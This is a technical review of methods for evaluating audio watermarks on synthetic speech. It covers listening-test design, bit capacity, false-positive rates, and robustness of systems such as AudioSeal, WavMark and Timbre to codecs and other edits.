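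The researchers had set a bound of 5 points in either direction. They used two one-sided tests, one to rule out a loss of 5 points or more and the other to rule out a gain of the same size. With a 5 per cent error rate for each test, this is the same as checking that the 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely within the bounds. The interval ran from −0.6 to +1.4 points, so the watermark passed.

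For the 1,000 Arabic pairs, the marked answer won 201 times and the unmarked one 181 times. The difference was not significant (p = 0.33), but the equivalence test did not show equivalence either (p = 0.06), because the 90 per cent interval of about −1.2 to +5.2 points extends just past the upper bound. A tester who looked only for a significant difference would have reported success, but the Arabic result is inconclusive.

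In an ABX test, only scores above 50 per cent count against the watermark, so one bound is enough. The table uses a bound of 55 per cent, which means accepting a watermark that people hear in fewer than one trial in ten:

| Answers | Correct answers needed to reject guessing | Chance of missing a true rate of 55% | Most correct answers that still rule out 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 70 | 74% | 56 |
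| 200 | 113 | 64% | 97 |
| 640 | 342 | 20% | 330 |

With 120 answers, the watermark would pass only if listeners did worse than chance. A perfectly inaudible watermark would pass only about one time in four. With 640 answers, it would pass about 80 per cent of the time.

A small panel can still support the weaker claim that listeners answer correctly less than 60 per cent of the time. For this claim, 120 answers are enough if no more than 62 are correct, and an inaudible watermark would pass about two times in three. But at 60 per cent, people would be hearing the watermark in one trial out of five and guessing in the rest, and many operators would not accept that.

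These calculations treat all answers as independent, but some people hear better than others and some clips are harder to judge. As a result, 640 answers from 64 people and many clips are more informative about the public than 640 answers from four people.

### Conditions that change the result

Room noise and small loudspeakers can hide a faint watermark, so tests of inaudibility need good headphones in a quiet place. In the MUSHRA-like test described in *Subjective quality evaluation of personalized own voice reconstruction systems* (2025), the 25 participants sat in soundproof booths and wore open-backed headphones calibrated to a fixed level. All had normal hearing from 125 Hz to 8 kHz, the upper limit for audio sampled at 16 kHz. Testing a watermark that reaches higher frequencies would require checking listeners' hearing above 8 kHz.

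A less controlled listening test can suit a particular use. The eight people who tested *Ultrasound Watermark* listened on a smartphone, as they would during a call, and reported few noticeable artefacts. This result is relevant to phone calls but is weak evidence of how the same recording would sound on headphones.

Online panels are cheaper and can be reliable when the differences are large. *Crowdsourcing MUSHRA Tests in the Age of Generative Speech Technologies* (2025) compared such panels with in-house experts who used wired headphones. The correlation with the experts' scores was 0.95 for Prolific participants and 0.89 for Amazon Mechanical Turk participants. Results became stable at about 15 responses per item on Prolific and 25 on Mechanical Turk. However, the test used codecs at 6 to 16 kilobits per second, whose faults are much easier to hear than a good watermark.

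Training listeners makes a test more sensitive. Many post-hoc watermarks have adjustable strength, so listeners can first hear the mark at several times its normal amplitude and learn what to listen for. They should also be able to replay short passages and switch quickly between clips, because fine details of a sound are hard to remember. Breaks help too, because tired listeners start to guess.

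An average can hide one unusually good listener. If one person in a panel of 20 always hears the watermark and the others guess, the expected score is only 52.5 per cent. But picking out the best performer afterwards is misleading. When 20 people guess on ten trials each, there is about a one-in-five chance that someone gets at least nine right. The tester should give that person a new set of trials and count only the new results.

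The clips must have the same loudness, or listeners may recognise X by its volume. *French Listening Tests for the Assessment of Intelligibility, Quality, and Identity* (2025) set all its recordings to −36 LUFS (a standard unit of loudness), and *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (2026) used −24 LUFS for its comparative MOS test. Testers should apply a single volume change to the whole clip, so that they do not remove fluctuations caused by the watermark. They should report the original loudness difference separately.

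The choice of clips can decide the outcome of a listening test, because a random sample can easily miss the moments when a watermark is most audible, such as pauses. The ITU's method for small impairments calls for critical material, meaning clips that expose the weaknesses of the system under test. Testers can look for such clips by measuring where the watermark is loudest relative to the host audio and then listening to those passages. They need to search separately for each system, because clips that are hard for AudioSeal may be easy for WavMark. A random sample is still useful for estimating how often ordinary users would hear the watermark.

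Attention checks remove people who click without listening. *MUSHRA-1S* (2025) included written instructions that participants had to follow and clips with known answers, including speech compressed to 6 kilobits per second. In AudioSeal's test, participants had to give the anchor the lowest score at least 80 per cent of the time. These checks show that people are paying attention, but someone who can't hear a faint watermark can still pass them.

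Stricter checks can bias the panel. *XAttnMark* excluded four of its 16 listeners because they failed more than twice to identify the hidden original. People who cannot hear the best watermarks will often make that mistake, so the rule may have removed some of these listeners. The French test used a safer rule, excluding anyone who rated the hidden original below 80 in more than 15 per cent of trials. A listener could therefore give the original and a good watermark equally high marks without being excluded.

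The most useful check in an ABX test is to include a version of the watermark just strong enough for trained listeners to hear. If the panel detects that version but not the normal one, the result is some evidence that the normal watermark is inaudible. If it detects neither, the headphones, the clips or the listeners may not have been good enough to reveal the difference.

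## Measuring how many bits are carried

A listening test measures how much a watermark reduces fidelity. The operator also needs to know how much information the watermark carries. Papers report this as capacity, but they use the word for four different quantities.

The *nominal payload* is the number of bits the embedder writes into a clip or segment. The *bit rate* is that number divided by the length of the audio. A third quantity is the number of bits the decoder gets right. The *net payload* is the number of bits left for the operator's own information after subtracting those used for error correction and protection against false alarms.

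Bit rates can mislead when a message repeats. In *SyncGuard*, Gan, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a watermark that writes its whole message into every frame and give its capacity as 32 bits per second. A ten-second clip carries only one 32-bit message, or 3.2 bits per second. A paper should therefore state the length of the message and the shortest clip that can hold it. Gan and colleagues also trained versions with 64 and 96 bits, which showed that the watermark can carry more than the 32 bits used in their main tests. Up to 64 bits, accuracy under added noise stayed near 100 per cent and the SNR near 27 dB, and both fell at 96.

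The number of correct bits overstates the information carried, because guessing gets half of them right. The nominal payload also overstates it, because some of the bits aren't part of the message. WavMark uses 10 of its 32 bits for a pattern that locates the watermark, which leaves 22 for the message. TrustMark, an image watermark that Kazempourradi and colleagues tested, writes 100 bits, with 61 for the message, 35 for error correction and 4 for the version.

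### Watermarks with no payload

A *zero-bit* watermark, such as Perth, signals only that it is present. Its detector cannot distinguish one customer's marked clips from another's. The right measure is the share of marked clips the detector finds at a fixed false-positive rate.

San Roman and colleagues designed AudioSeal around detection because they expect robustness to rise as the payload shrinks. Results from *MARC* fit this view. In one test, a second person wrote another watermark over a 12-bit one. The detector still found the owner's mark in 90 per cent of clips, down from 94, but bit accuracy fell from 98 to 88 per cent. If bit errors were independent, the share of messages with all 12 bits correct would fall from 78 to 22 per cent.

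### Information left after errors

Suppose each decoded bit is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. Information theory calls this a binary symmetric channel, and each bit sent through it can carry at most

1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

H(p) is the uncertainty about whether a received bit is right. At 90 per cent bit accuracy, the error rate p is 0.1 and H(p) is 0.332 + 0.137 = 0.469, so each bit carries 1 − 0.469, or about 0.53, bits of information. A nominal payload of 16 bits therefore carries about 8.5 bits of information.

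| Bit accuracy | Information per bit | Information in 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 3.0 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 8.5 |
| 95% | 0.71 | 11.4 |
| 99% | 0.92 | 14.7 |

Tancik, Mildenhall and Ng (2019), in *StegaStamp*, used this formula to compare image watermarks with different message lengths. Their system, which survives printing and photographing, recovered 99 per cent of bits correctly and carried 571 bits per million pixels. A version with less varied training recovered 89 per cent correctly and carried 318 bits per million pixels.

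The formula gives a limit for long messages, and short messages fall well below it. One standard 15-bit code carries 7 message bits and corrects any two errors. At 90 per cent bit accuracy, it would fail about 18 per cent of the time. A stronger 15-bit code corrects three errors and fails 6 per cent of the time, but carries only 5 message bits.

Longer messages also need a margin below the formula's limit. For 100 nominal bits at 95 per cent accuracy, the formula allows 71 bits, but Tancik and colleagues used an error-correcting code that carries 56. The code writes 96 bits in total and corrects about five errors. If each bit independently had a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, decoding would fail on roughly a third of images. The code works in practice because mean accuracy in their controlled tests was 98.7 per cent.

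### Chance matches

An operator also has to rule out accidental matches. If unmarked audio decodes to fair, independent bits, the chance that at least k of n bits match a given message is

P = [C(n, k) + C(n, k + 1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i bits out of n. Requiring all 16 bits to match gives a false alarm in one of 65,536 unmarked clips, or about 15 in a million. Allowing up to two wrong bits admits 1 + 16 + 120 = 137 different strings, so the false-positive rate rises 137-fold, to about one in 480.

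Kazempourradi and colleagues require a rate of at most one in a million, which no threshold can achieve with 16 bits. Longer messages reach it while tolerating errors:

| Message length | Matches needed for one in a million | Wrong bits allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | Impossible | – |
| 20 bits | 20 | 0 |
| 32 bits | 30 | 2 |
| 40 bits | 35 | 5 |
| 100 bits | 74 | 26 |

This test works only if the verifier already knows which message to expect. A 100-bit message with 26 errors can be confirmed as the expected customer's, but a decoder could rarely recover the message without that knowledge.

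Decoders may not output 0 and 1 equally often on unmarked audio. Fernandez ran WavMark's decoder on 10,000 unmarked speech clips and found it heavily biased towards 0. If each decoded bit had a 70 per cent chance of being 0, a 16-bit message of all zeros would match about one unmarked clip in 300 instead of one in 65,536, while a message of all ones would almost never match.

Averaging over messages hides this problem. *LaWa* (2024), a paper on image watermarking, compares predicted and measured false-positive rates for 48-bit messages. The measured rate, averaged over 100 random messages, falls below the prediction at the stricter thresholds. But a random bit matches the decoder's output half the time, however biased the decoder is, so the average will be close to the prediction even if some messages have far too many false alarms. Testers should measure the rate for the messages they actually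 use.

Error correction can make false alarms more common, because the decoder accepts any string close enough to a valid one. TrustMark's code corrects up to five errors, and it should accept about 0.2 per cent of unmarked images if the decoded bits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that TrustMark's variants accepted 5.9 to 15.3 per cent, and they recommend checking for the expected payload instead.

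Measuring low false-positive rates takes many recordings. By one calculation, a tester who sees no false positives needs 3,688 independent recordings to show that the rate is below one in a thousand.

### Tracing one customer among many

If the operator compares a clip with every customer's message, each comparison is another chance of a false match. *The Stable Signature* (2023) gives the combined rate for N customers as

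1 − (1 − P)ᴺ ≈ N · P

With exact 16-bit matching and 1,000 customers, about 1.5 per cent of unmarked clips would match somebody. The table shows the message length needed to keep the combined rate below one in a million:

| Customers | Every bit must match | Two wrong bits allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 bits | 29 bits |
| 1,000 | 30 bits | 40 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 40 bits | 51 bits |

Twenty bits can give a million customers different numbers, so with exact matching, half of the 40-bit message goes to preventing false alarms. A separate presence detector can save those bits. AudioSeal has one, so it can use all 16 payload bits for tracing. To test WavMark on the same task, San Roman and colleagues gave it 32 bits and reserved half of them for detection.

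Marked clips can also be matched to the wrong model version. In a simulation with 10,000 versions, averaged over various edits, AudioSeal traced 56.4 per cent of clips to the right version and WavMark 54.4 per cent. AudioSeal matched 11.8 per cent of the clips it detected to the wrong version, and WavMark 4.0 per cent. When 10,000 messages are chosen at random from 65,536 possible ones, each has on average 2.4 others in use that differ by a single bit, so one bit error can easily lead to the wrong version.

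### Errors that come in clusters

Mean bit accuracy is a poor guide to how many messages arrive intact. In RAW-Bench, AudioSeal averaged 91 per cent bit accuracy on speech under the harsher attacks. If errors were independent, only 0.91¹⁶, or 22 per cent, of its messages would be intact. Özer and colleagues measured 72 per cent. The gap is even larger for WavMark:

| System | Message | Bit accuracy | Intact if errors were independent | Intact as measured |
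|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSeal | 16 bits | 91% | 22% | 72% |
| Timbre | 30 bits | 94% | 16% | 78% |
| WavMark | 16 bits | 80% | 3% | 77% |

AudioSeal's errors cluster in particular attacks. Across all types of audio, 12 of the 20 attacks left at least 88 per cent of its messages intact. It lost every message under Descript Audio Codec and under polarity inversion (which turns the waveform upside down), and 94 per cent under a phase shift.

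The binary-channel formula should therefore be applied to each attack separately. Suppose half of all clips decode perfectly and the other half at random. Mean bit accuracy is then 75 per cent, and the formula gives 3 bits out of 16 per clip. In fact, half the clips deliver all 16 bits and the rest deliver none, even with error correction within each clip.

Bit accuracies also have different baselines. Under the two neural codecs, WavMark scored 0 per cent, although guessing would give 50, probably because its decoder returns nothing when it can't find the locating pattern. SilentCipher scored 32 and 33 per cent. Its "bit" accuracy probably counts symbols, since its 23.8-bit message is equivalent to 15 symbols with three possible values each, and guessing would get a third of those right.

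A score below the baseline can still mean that much of the message is recoverable. After polarity inversion, AudioSeal decoded 18 per cent of its bits correctly, so flipping every decoded bit would give 82 per cent. A decoder could also invert the waveform again and repeat the decoding.

### MelShield and the choice of a quality limit

One way to measure capacity is to set a minimum quality and find the largest payload that meets it. *MelShield* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for a watermark that alters the mel-spectrogram just before a vocoder turns it into speech.

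A secret key generates a pattern of +1s and −1s for each payload bit, covering the middle frequency bands for the length of the clip. The embedder adds the pattern for a 1 and subtracts it for a 0. It divides the sum by the square root of the number of bits, which keeps the total power roughly constant but leaves less power for each bit as the payload grows. It also weakens the mark in quiet frames. To read the payload, the verifier computes the suspect clip's mel-spectrogram, subtracts the stored mel-spectrogram of the unmarked clip, and checks whether the remainder correlates positively or negatively with each pattern.

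The PESQ scores below use natural recordings as the reference:

| Payload per clip | DiffWave PESQ | DiffWave bit accuracy | HiFi-GAN PESQ | HiFi-GAN bit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.70 | – | 3.85 | – |
| 16 bits | 3.68 | 100% | 3.82 | 100% |
| 48 bits | 3.60 | 99.8% | 3.80 | 100% |
| 128 bits | 3.50 | 97.7% | 3.77 | 100% |
| 256 bits | 3.35 | 95.7% | 3.65 | 100% |
| 512 bits | 3.23 | 93.1% | 3.60 | 99.7% |

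Jin and colleagues report 128 bits per clip for DiffWave and 1,024 for HiFi-GAN, with a minimum PESQ of 3.5 and bit accuracy above 95 per cent. The clips last from one to ten seconds.

The PESQ limit of 3.5 seems arbitrary, and the result depends heavily on it. Raising it to 3.6 would cut DiffWave's capacity to 48 bits. The limit also allows HiFi-GAN a larger drop in PESQ, because unmarked HiFi-GAN is 0.35 above it and unmarked DiffWave is only 0.20 above it. If the watermark could lower PESQ by at most 0.20 in both cases, the table would give 128 bits for DiffWave and 256 for HiFi-GAN, a twofold difference instead of an eightfold one.

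The accuracy requirement is loose too. At 97.7 per cent bit accuracy, only about 5 per cent of 128-bit messages would be intact if errors were independent. Ideal error correction would leave most of the payload usable, about 108 bits, but the headline figure does not subtract the bits used for correction.

Jin and colleagues suggest accepting a clip as marked if more than 61 per cent of its bits match. This threshold is safer with longer messages. If the bits are fair and independent, about 11 per cent of unmarked clips would pass with a 32-bit message, about 0.5 per cent with 128 bits, and almost none with 512.

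The payload tests included no attacks, and the robustness tests used only 32 bits, so it is unknown how many of the 1,024 bits would survive an MP3 export. The stored spectrogram also makes decoding much easier than it is for AudioSeal or WavMark, which need only the suspect clip. To choose the right spectrogram, the verifier must already have matched the clip to a record, which could identify the customer without the watermark.

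### Asymmetric Phase Coding and the size of a signature

A digital signature needs a large payload even if there is only one customer. The signer computes it from a message with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the message and whether it has changed. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Phase Coding Audio Watermarking*, write a complete 64-byte signature into the audio. Their system, APC, shows how much the definition of capacity matters:

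| What is counted | Bits | Bits per second in a ten-second clip |
|---|---|---|
| The signer's message | 392 | 39 |
| Message, signature and length field | 920 | 92 |
| All of these with error correction | 1,160 | 116 |

Even an empty message needs 768 bits, 48 times AudioSeal's payload. The standard 1,160 bits need at least 4.09 seconds of audio.

APC embeds the data in two ways, and either is enough for verification. One sets the phase of selected frequencies to +90 or −90 degrees. The other rounds the difference in strength between neighbouring frequencies to an even or odd multiple of a fixed step, much like the even-and-odd scheme from capacity theory.

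A signature fails if a single bit is wrong after error correction. APC uses a Reed–Solomon code, which corrects up to 15 wrong bytes out of 145, however many bits are wrong in each. The code therefore handles clustered errors better than scattered ones. It can correct 120 wrong bits if they fill 15 bytes, but if 2 per cent of bits are wrong at random, about 22 bytes are damaged and correction usually fails.

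On 1,905 ten-second speech clips, the system verified between 98.3 and 99.8 per cent of signatures under eight mild conditions, including MP3 compression. It had no false acceptances in 3,810 checks of unsigned audio or 30,480 checks with the wrong key. Its PESQ was 3.82, compared with 4.45 for AudioSeal on the same recordings.

To find out how much of this loss comes from the payload, Yang and colleagues varied the payload of an earlier version on 30 clips:

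| System | Payload | PESQ | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSeal | 16 bits | 4.49 | 27.3 dB |
| Earlier APC | 16 bits | 4.20 | 26.4 dB |
| Earlier APC | 1,160 bits | 3.52 | 15.6 dB |

The larger payload therefore accounts for 0.68 of the 0.97 difference in PESQ. The SNR fell by 10.8 dB, but writing 72.5 times as many bits at the same power per bit should have lowered it by 18.6 dB. Fixed overhead probably explains the gap. APC also writes a 96-bit header and repeats short messages, so the total number of bits written rises only 11- to 14-fold, which would lower the SNR by 10.5 to 11.4 dB.

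A better design recovered much of the lost quality. The earlier version changed the phase in eight frames for every one that the decoder read. Changing only the frame that the decoder reads raised PESQ by 0.43 on the main test set, and all the improvements together raised it by 0.60, with the same payload.

A larger payload can also reduce robustness. The normal signature covers the message but not the sound, so an attacker can copy the signature into another recording. An optional mode also signs a description of the audio, which increases the data to 1,952 bits. PESQ falls by only 0.04, but a ten-second clip has room for one copy of the data in the frequency strengths instead of two. After MP3 compression, 96.1 per cent of clips pass verification, compared with 99.7 per cent in the normal mode.

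An operator can avoid most of these drawbacks by storing the signatures in a database and using a short watermark as an index. But then every check depends on the database, and 16 bits can distinguish only 65,536 records. Anyone with AudioSeal's public embedder can also embed a valid index in other audio. Yang and colleagues did this on all 30 clips they tried, whereas none of the APC marks they signed with an attacker's key passed verification.

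## Measuring survival of edits

An operator can use a payload only if it survives the edits made to the clip after release. To measure survival, a tester chooses attacks that match the intended use, sets their strengths, fixes the false-positive rate on unmarked audio, and reports detection and message accuracy for each attack. Details at any of these steps can determine the result. In published tests, WavMark's detection rate after Descript Audio Codec ranges from 0 to 99 per cent.

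### Choosing attacks and their strengths

The attacks should resemble the processing the audio will undergo in use. *StreamMark* (2026) describes a watermark for headsets and online meetings, so its tests include Opus, a codec common in internet calls. The decoder's accuracy was above 99.89 per cent after Opus and 87.26 per cent after MP3 at 8 kilobits per second. A music service would learn little from such a harsh MP3 setting, but should test mixing and speed changes.

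An attack name such as "cropping" is too vague to describe a test. *CRAW* (2026) separates three kinds of cropping and scores robustness on a scale where 1 is perfect. AudioSeal scored 0.995 with the middle or end of a clip removed but only 0.101 with the beginning removed, a weakness that a test that only trimmed endings would have missed.

One strength per attack isn't enough either. Brulec, Karawade and Kinzinger (2026), in *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis*, tested their own watermark, DeltaMark, and AudioSeal after EnCodec at five bit rates. Each system carried 16 bits, and the test set had 2,000 three-second clips. "Flagged" is the share of clips in which the detector reported a watermark, and "intact" is the share of marked clips that the system both detected and decoded without error:

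| EnCodec rate (kilobits per second) | DeltaMark: marked / unmarked flagged | DeltaMark: intact | AudioSeal: marked / unmarked flagged | AudioSeal: intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 99.9% / 2.2% | 84.0% | 100.0% / 0.5% | 65.0% |
| 12 | 99.4% / 1.2% | 75.8% | 97.9% / 0.5% | 19.8% |
| 6 | 92.5% / 1.5% | 37.0% | 60.5% / 3.0% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 54.6% / 1.3% | 4.1% | 41.5% / 5.3% | 0.0% |
| 1.5 | 7.3% / 1.4% | 0.0% | 26.9% / 7.6% | 0.0% |

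AudioSeal is robust to EnCodec in the top row but not in the bottom three, so a paper could truthfully report either result depending on which rows it used.

### False alarms after an attack

An attack can make a detector flag unmarked audio. In the last row of the table, AudioSeal flags 26.9 per cent of marked clips, but also 7.6 per cent of unmarked clips that went through the same codec. White noise 20 dB below the speech raised DeltaMark's false-positive rate to 15.1 per cent, although Brulec and colleagues had set the threshold so that the rate would average 1 per cent over a mixture of attacks. Testers should therefore put both marked and unmarked clips through every attack.

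The detection threshold can be the same for all attacks or set separately for each one. A single threshold is closer to real use, because an operator doesn't know what has happened to an incoming clip. *Deep Audio Watermarks are Shallow* (O'Reilly, Pardo and colleagues, 2025) sets a separate threshold for each attack, so that the detector always flags 1 per cent of unmarked clips. This shows how well the detector can still separate marked from unmarked audio, but an operator may not achieve the same result. It is best to report results for both methods, or at least to give the measured false-positive rate next to every detection rate.

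A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent is also a loose limit. On San Roman and colleagues' hypothetical platform with a billion clips a day, it would produce about ten million false alarms daily. A watermark that performs well at 1 per cent may do much worse at the lower rate such a platform would need.

Some papers report detection without a threshold. *NeuMark* (Wu, Huang and Toda, 2026) averages the detector's confidence that marked clips are marked and its confidence that unmarked clips are unmarked. By this measure, Timbre scores only 0.70 on unattacked audio, even though it decodes every bit. If its confidence is the share of matching bits, a 60 per cent match on unmarked speech would produce this score, since (1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.7. Yet a threshold between 60 and 100 per cent might separate the two groups almost perfectly. Reporting the detection rate at a stated false-positive rate avoids this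 problem.

Detection and message accuracy need separate columns because they can differ greatly. After a filter removed most sound below 1.5 kHz, DeltaMark's detector found every watermark, but only 13.8 per cent of messages were intact. The watermark could still be used to label speech as synthetic, but it was too unreliable to identify the customer who generated it.

### RAW-Bench

Özer and colleagues built RAW-Bench from uncompressed recordings with sample rates of at least 44.1 kHz, so that earlier compression could not affect the results. Its 20 distortions cover mixing with noise or reverberation, changes in dynamics, filtering, low-level edits such as time stretching, and both conventional and neural codecs.

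Five expert listeners helped divide most of these into milder settings, meant to be inaudible, and harsher ones, meant to be audible but still acceptable. For example, the listeners agreed that noise 40 to 60 dB below the signal was almost imperceptible, while noise 20 to 40 dB below it was audible but tolerable. However, a single boundary can't suit every clip, because a noise level that is inaudible under loud music may be obvious in a pause between words.

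The table gives message accuracy under some of the harsher settings, averaged over speech, music and environmental sound:

| Attack | AudioSeal | SilentCipher | Timbre | WavMark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 93% | 29% | 80% | 74% |
| Reverberation | 22% | 45% | 57% | 73% |
| Time stretch | 72% | 0% | 90% | 60% |
| Time shift | 6% | 24% | 99% or more | 99% or more |
| Polarity inversion | 0% | 98% | 99% or more | 99% or more |
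| MP3 | 92% | 14% | 92% | 29% |
| EnCodec | 65% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Descript Audio Codec | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

No system recovered messages after Descript Audio Codec, even at the milder setting. Only AudioSeal survived EnCodec. Özer and colleagues attribute this to AudioSeal's network being based on EnCodec's.

They call the time shift a "phase shift" but give its size in seconds, up to a tenth of a second in either direction. AudioSeal's failure under this shift fits the cropping results in *CRAW*, since removing the start of a clip shifts the rest earlier, while removing the end does not. Both results suggest that AudioSeal's message decoder depends on where the clip begins.

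Retraining AudioSeal on the harsher attacks fixed some weaknesses. Message accuracy rose from 57 to 98 per cent after high-pass filtering, which removes low frequencies, and from 0 to 72 per cent after polarity inversion. It remained at 0 after encoding with Descript Audio Codec and at 3 per cent after a time shift.

### AudioMarkBench and a study of nine systems

*AudioMarkBench* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested AudioSeal, Timbre and WavMark on 20,000 clips of volunteers speaking 25 languages and another 20,000 from audiobooks. Twelve of its 15 attacks are ordinary edits and codecs that require no knowledge of the watermark. The other three assume an attacker who can query the detector or has a full copy of the system.

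Thresholds were set to keep both false positives and missed watermarks below 1 per cent on unattacked audio, and errors were then counted after each attack. The systems made few errors after filtering, echoes and time stretching. Opus and the neural codecs EnCodec and SoundStream caused very high rates of missed watermarks, even though the ViSQOL quality score stayed at 3 or more. An attacker with a copy of the system could defeat every detector with changes 20 dB below the speech. Forging a watermark was much harder without that access, although coarse quantisation, which stores each sample with fewer levels, pushed false positives above 20 per cent.

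In the benchmark, detectors missed more watermarks in women's speech than in men's when the researchers added noise. The difference for AudioSeal was highly statistically significant (p ≈ 0.0000024), but with 10,000 clips per group even a small difference can be significant, so the p-value is little guide to its size. The finding is still a good reason to report results by group.

Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested nine watermarks against 22 attacks in 109 settings, on both speech and singing. No watermark survived them all. Shifting the pitch reduced bit accuracy below 60 per cent for all nine, even when the ViSQOL score stayed above 4. But MaskMark, which they did not test, kept a detection rate of 100 per cent after a pitch shift in O'Reilly and colleagues' tests, so this limit does not apply to every watermark.

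They also played clips through loudspeakers and recorded them again. At half a metre, only WavMark and Timbre kept high bit accuracy, and at 2.5 and 5 metres most systems fell below 60 per cent. Each system was tested on only five clips, so these figures are rough. Changing the microphone or the loudspeaker made little difference, but most systems' accuracy was already close to chance.

Voice conversion, in which a model repeats speech in another voice, reduced bit accuracy to about 50 per cent for every watermark tested. Text-to-speech models that imitated a marked recording did the same. Timbre was an exception when the researchers trained text-to-speech models on speech with its watermark. The new speech carried the message with nearly 100 per cent accuracy, as Timbre's designers intended.

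Every system tested in the three benchmarks had serious failures, and neural processing was among the most damaging attacks in each benchmark. In all three, training on an attack usually helped against that attack but helped much less against unfamiliar ones. AudioSeal was the most robust system in AudioMarkBench, while Timbre was the most robust in RAW-Bench and in the study by Wen and colleagues. Each ranking depends on which attacks were included, so a system's average score on one benchmark does not predict how well it will perform under different edits.

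### Different results from the same codec

The benchmarks' results don't always hold elsewhere. O'Reilly and colleagues detected every AudioSeal, Timbre and WavMark watermark after Opus compression, although detectors had failed on Opus audio in AudioMarkBench. Differences in bit rate or software may explain this. WavMark did badly after MP3 compression in all three benchmarks, yet Brulec and colleagues recovered 86.9 per cent of its messages from MP3s at only 32 kilobits per second.

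Results for AudioSeal after compression with Descript Audio Codec differ widely. The codec's quality depends on how many codebooks it uses, because each one adds finer detail. RAW-Bench used seven to nine codebooks and recovered none of AudioSeal's messages, while Brulec and colleagues recovered 48, 73 and 90 per cent with seven, eight and nine. In tests by Wu and colleagues, AudioSeal's bit accuracy was 85 per cent after the 24 kHz version of the codec and 31 per cent after the 16 kHz version.

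A score of 31 per cent is too far below 50 to come from guessing. Something must have reversed many of the bits, and polarity inversion had a similar effect in RAW-Bench. Perhaps the codec inverted some waveforms or shifted them slightly in time, since AudioSeal is sensitive to both. A tester could check by aligning the codec's output with its input and comparing their signs, but none of these papers reports doing so.

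The decoding procedure probably explains much of WavMark's range from 0 to 99 per cent. Brulec and colleagues required an exact match of its locating pattern and detected nothing. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* assumed that the detector knew where each segment began, averaged the decoded bits over segments, counted how many matched a known message, and detected 99 per cent. The codec versions also differed, but Wu and colleagues found the same contrast within one test. After the 24 kHz codec, 91 per cent of WavMark's bits were correct, but its detection score was 0.55, barely above the 0.5 that a useless detector would score.

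### Quality limits on attacked audio

Robustness only matters against attacks that leave the audio usable. Replacing a clip with silence, for example, removes any watermark but destroys the clip. Testers therefore also need fidelity measures here, to decide which attacks to count.

Whether a watermark counts as surviving an attack can depend on the minimum audio quality required after the attack. Wen and colleagues used ViSQOL scores of at least 4 for high quality and at least 3 for moderate quality. Five of their nine systems survived low-pass filtering, which removes high frequencies, under the stricter limit but not under the looser one. For voice conversion and text-to-speech, they treated scores above half the unattacked level of 4.87 as a sign of substantial fidelity. That limit is about 2.43, well below the one they used for ordinary edits, so an attack can count as successful in one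 part of the study with audio that would be too poor in another.

Measured robustness also depends on which clip the attacked audio is compared with. Suppose an attack counts only if the attacked clip still has a ViSQOL score of at least 4 against the host, and two watermarks score 4.9 and 4.3 before any attack. The second watermark leaves less room for further damage, so the limit excludes more attacks on it and makes it look more robust than it is. AudioMarkBench avoids this by comparing the attacked clip with the watermarked one. Another solution is to choose the attack strengths on unmarked audio and apply the same ones to every system.

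Even with a fair reference, the measures can badly misjudge an attack. Polarity inversion multiplies every sample by −1, which listeners cannot hear in mono. (In stereo, inverting only one channel is easy to hear.) If the original is x, the attacked clip is −x and the change is −2x, which has four times the power of the original:

SNR = 10 · log₁₀(1/4) = −6 dB

Measured by SNR, multiplying the speech signal by −1 is worse than adding noise as loud as the speech. Its SI-SNR is infinite, because SI-SNR allows the original to be rescaled before the comparison, and scaling it by −1 leaves no error. In practice, programs print a very large number because of rounding. SI-SNR is the better measure here because the edit is inaudible. A tester who required an SNR of at least 20 dB would have excluded this edit, even though it destroys every AudioSeal message in RAW-Bench.

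Other harmless edits produce similar conflicts. The time-shift row assumes a delay long enough that the two waveforms no longer resemble each other:

| Edit | What a listener notices | SNR | SI-SNR | PESQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarity inversion in mono | Nothing | −6 dB | Unlimited | Unchanged |
| Volume cut to a tenth | Quieter speech | 0.9 dB | Unlimited | Almost unchanged |
| Time shift | Nothing | About −3 dB | Far below 0 dB | Almost unchanged |

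When Brulec and colleagues reduced the volume to a tenth of the original amplitude, AudioSeal delivered only 35.3 per cent of its messages, whereas WavMark delivered 98.9 per cent.

PESQ's alignment corrects time shifts, but not the small differences within words from neural resynthesis, which rebuilds speech from a compressed description. In Wen and colleagues' tests, the best voice-conversion model had a PESQ of 2.33 and a ViSQOL of 4.04. A minimum score of 3 would exclude this attack under PESQ but include it under ViSQOL.

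Codecs designed to sound good can fail a PESQ limit even without a watermark. *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness* reports PESQ scores of 3.63 for clean speech after EnCodec and about 2.5 to 2.6 after HiFi-Codec, another neural codec. Excluding such codecs for their PESQ scores would make watermarks look more robust than they are.

For resynthesised speech, it makes more sense to ask whether the clip still has the same words and voice and sounds acceptable. O'Reilly and colleagues measured the share of characters that a speech recogniser got wrong, the similarity of the speaker's voice (at most 1), and a no-reference prediction of listeners' ratings. The last two columns give the detection rate at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent:

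| Processing | Character errors | Voice similarity | Predicted rating | AudioSeal | Timbre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-pass filter | 1% | 0.80 | 2.53 | 100% | 100% |
| MP3 | 0% | 0.87 | 4.54 | 100% | 100% |
| SpeechTokenizer | 1% | 0.85 | 4.59 | 0% | 3% |
| FACodec | 1% | 0.88 | 4.79 | 0% | 1% |

The neural speech codecs SpeechTokenizer and FACodec scored about as well as MP3 on these measures, but they removed almost all of the AudioSeal and Timbre watermarks. The predicted ratings can fail to reflect a changed voice or invented sounds, so the other columns are essential, and a small listening test would strengthen the evidence.

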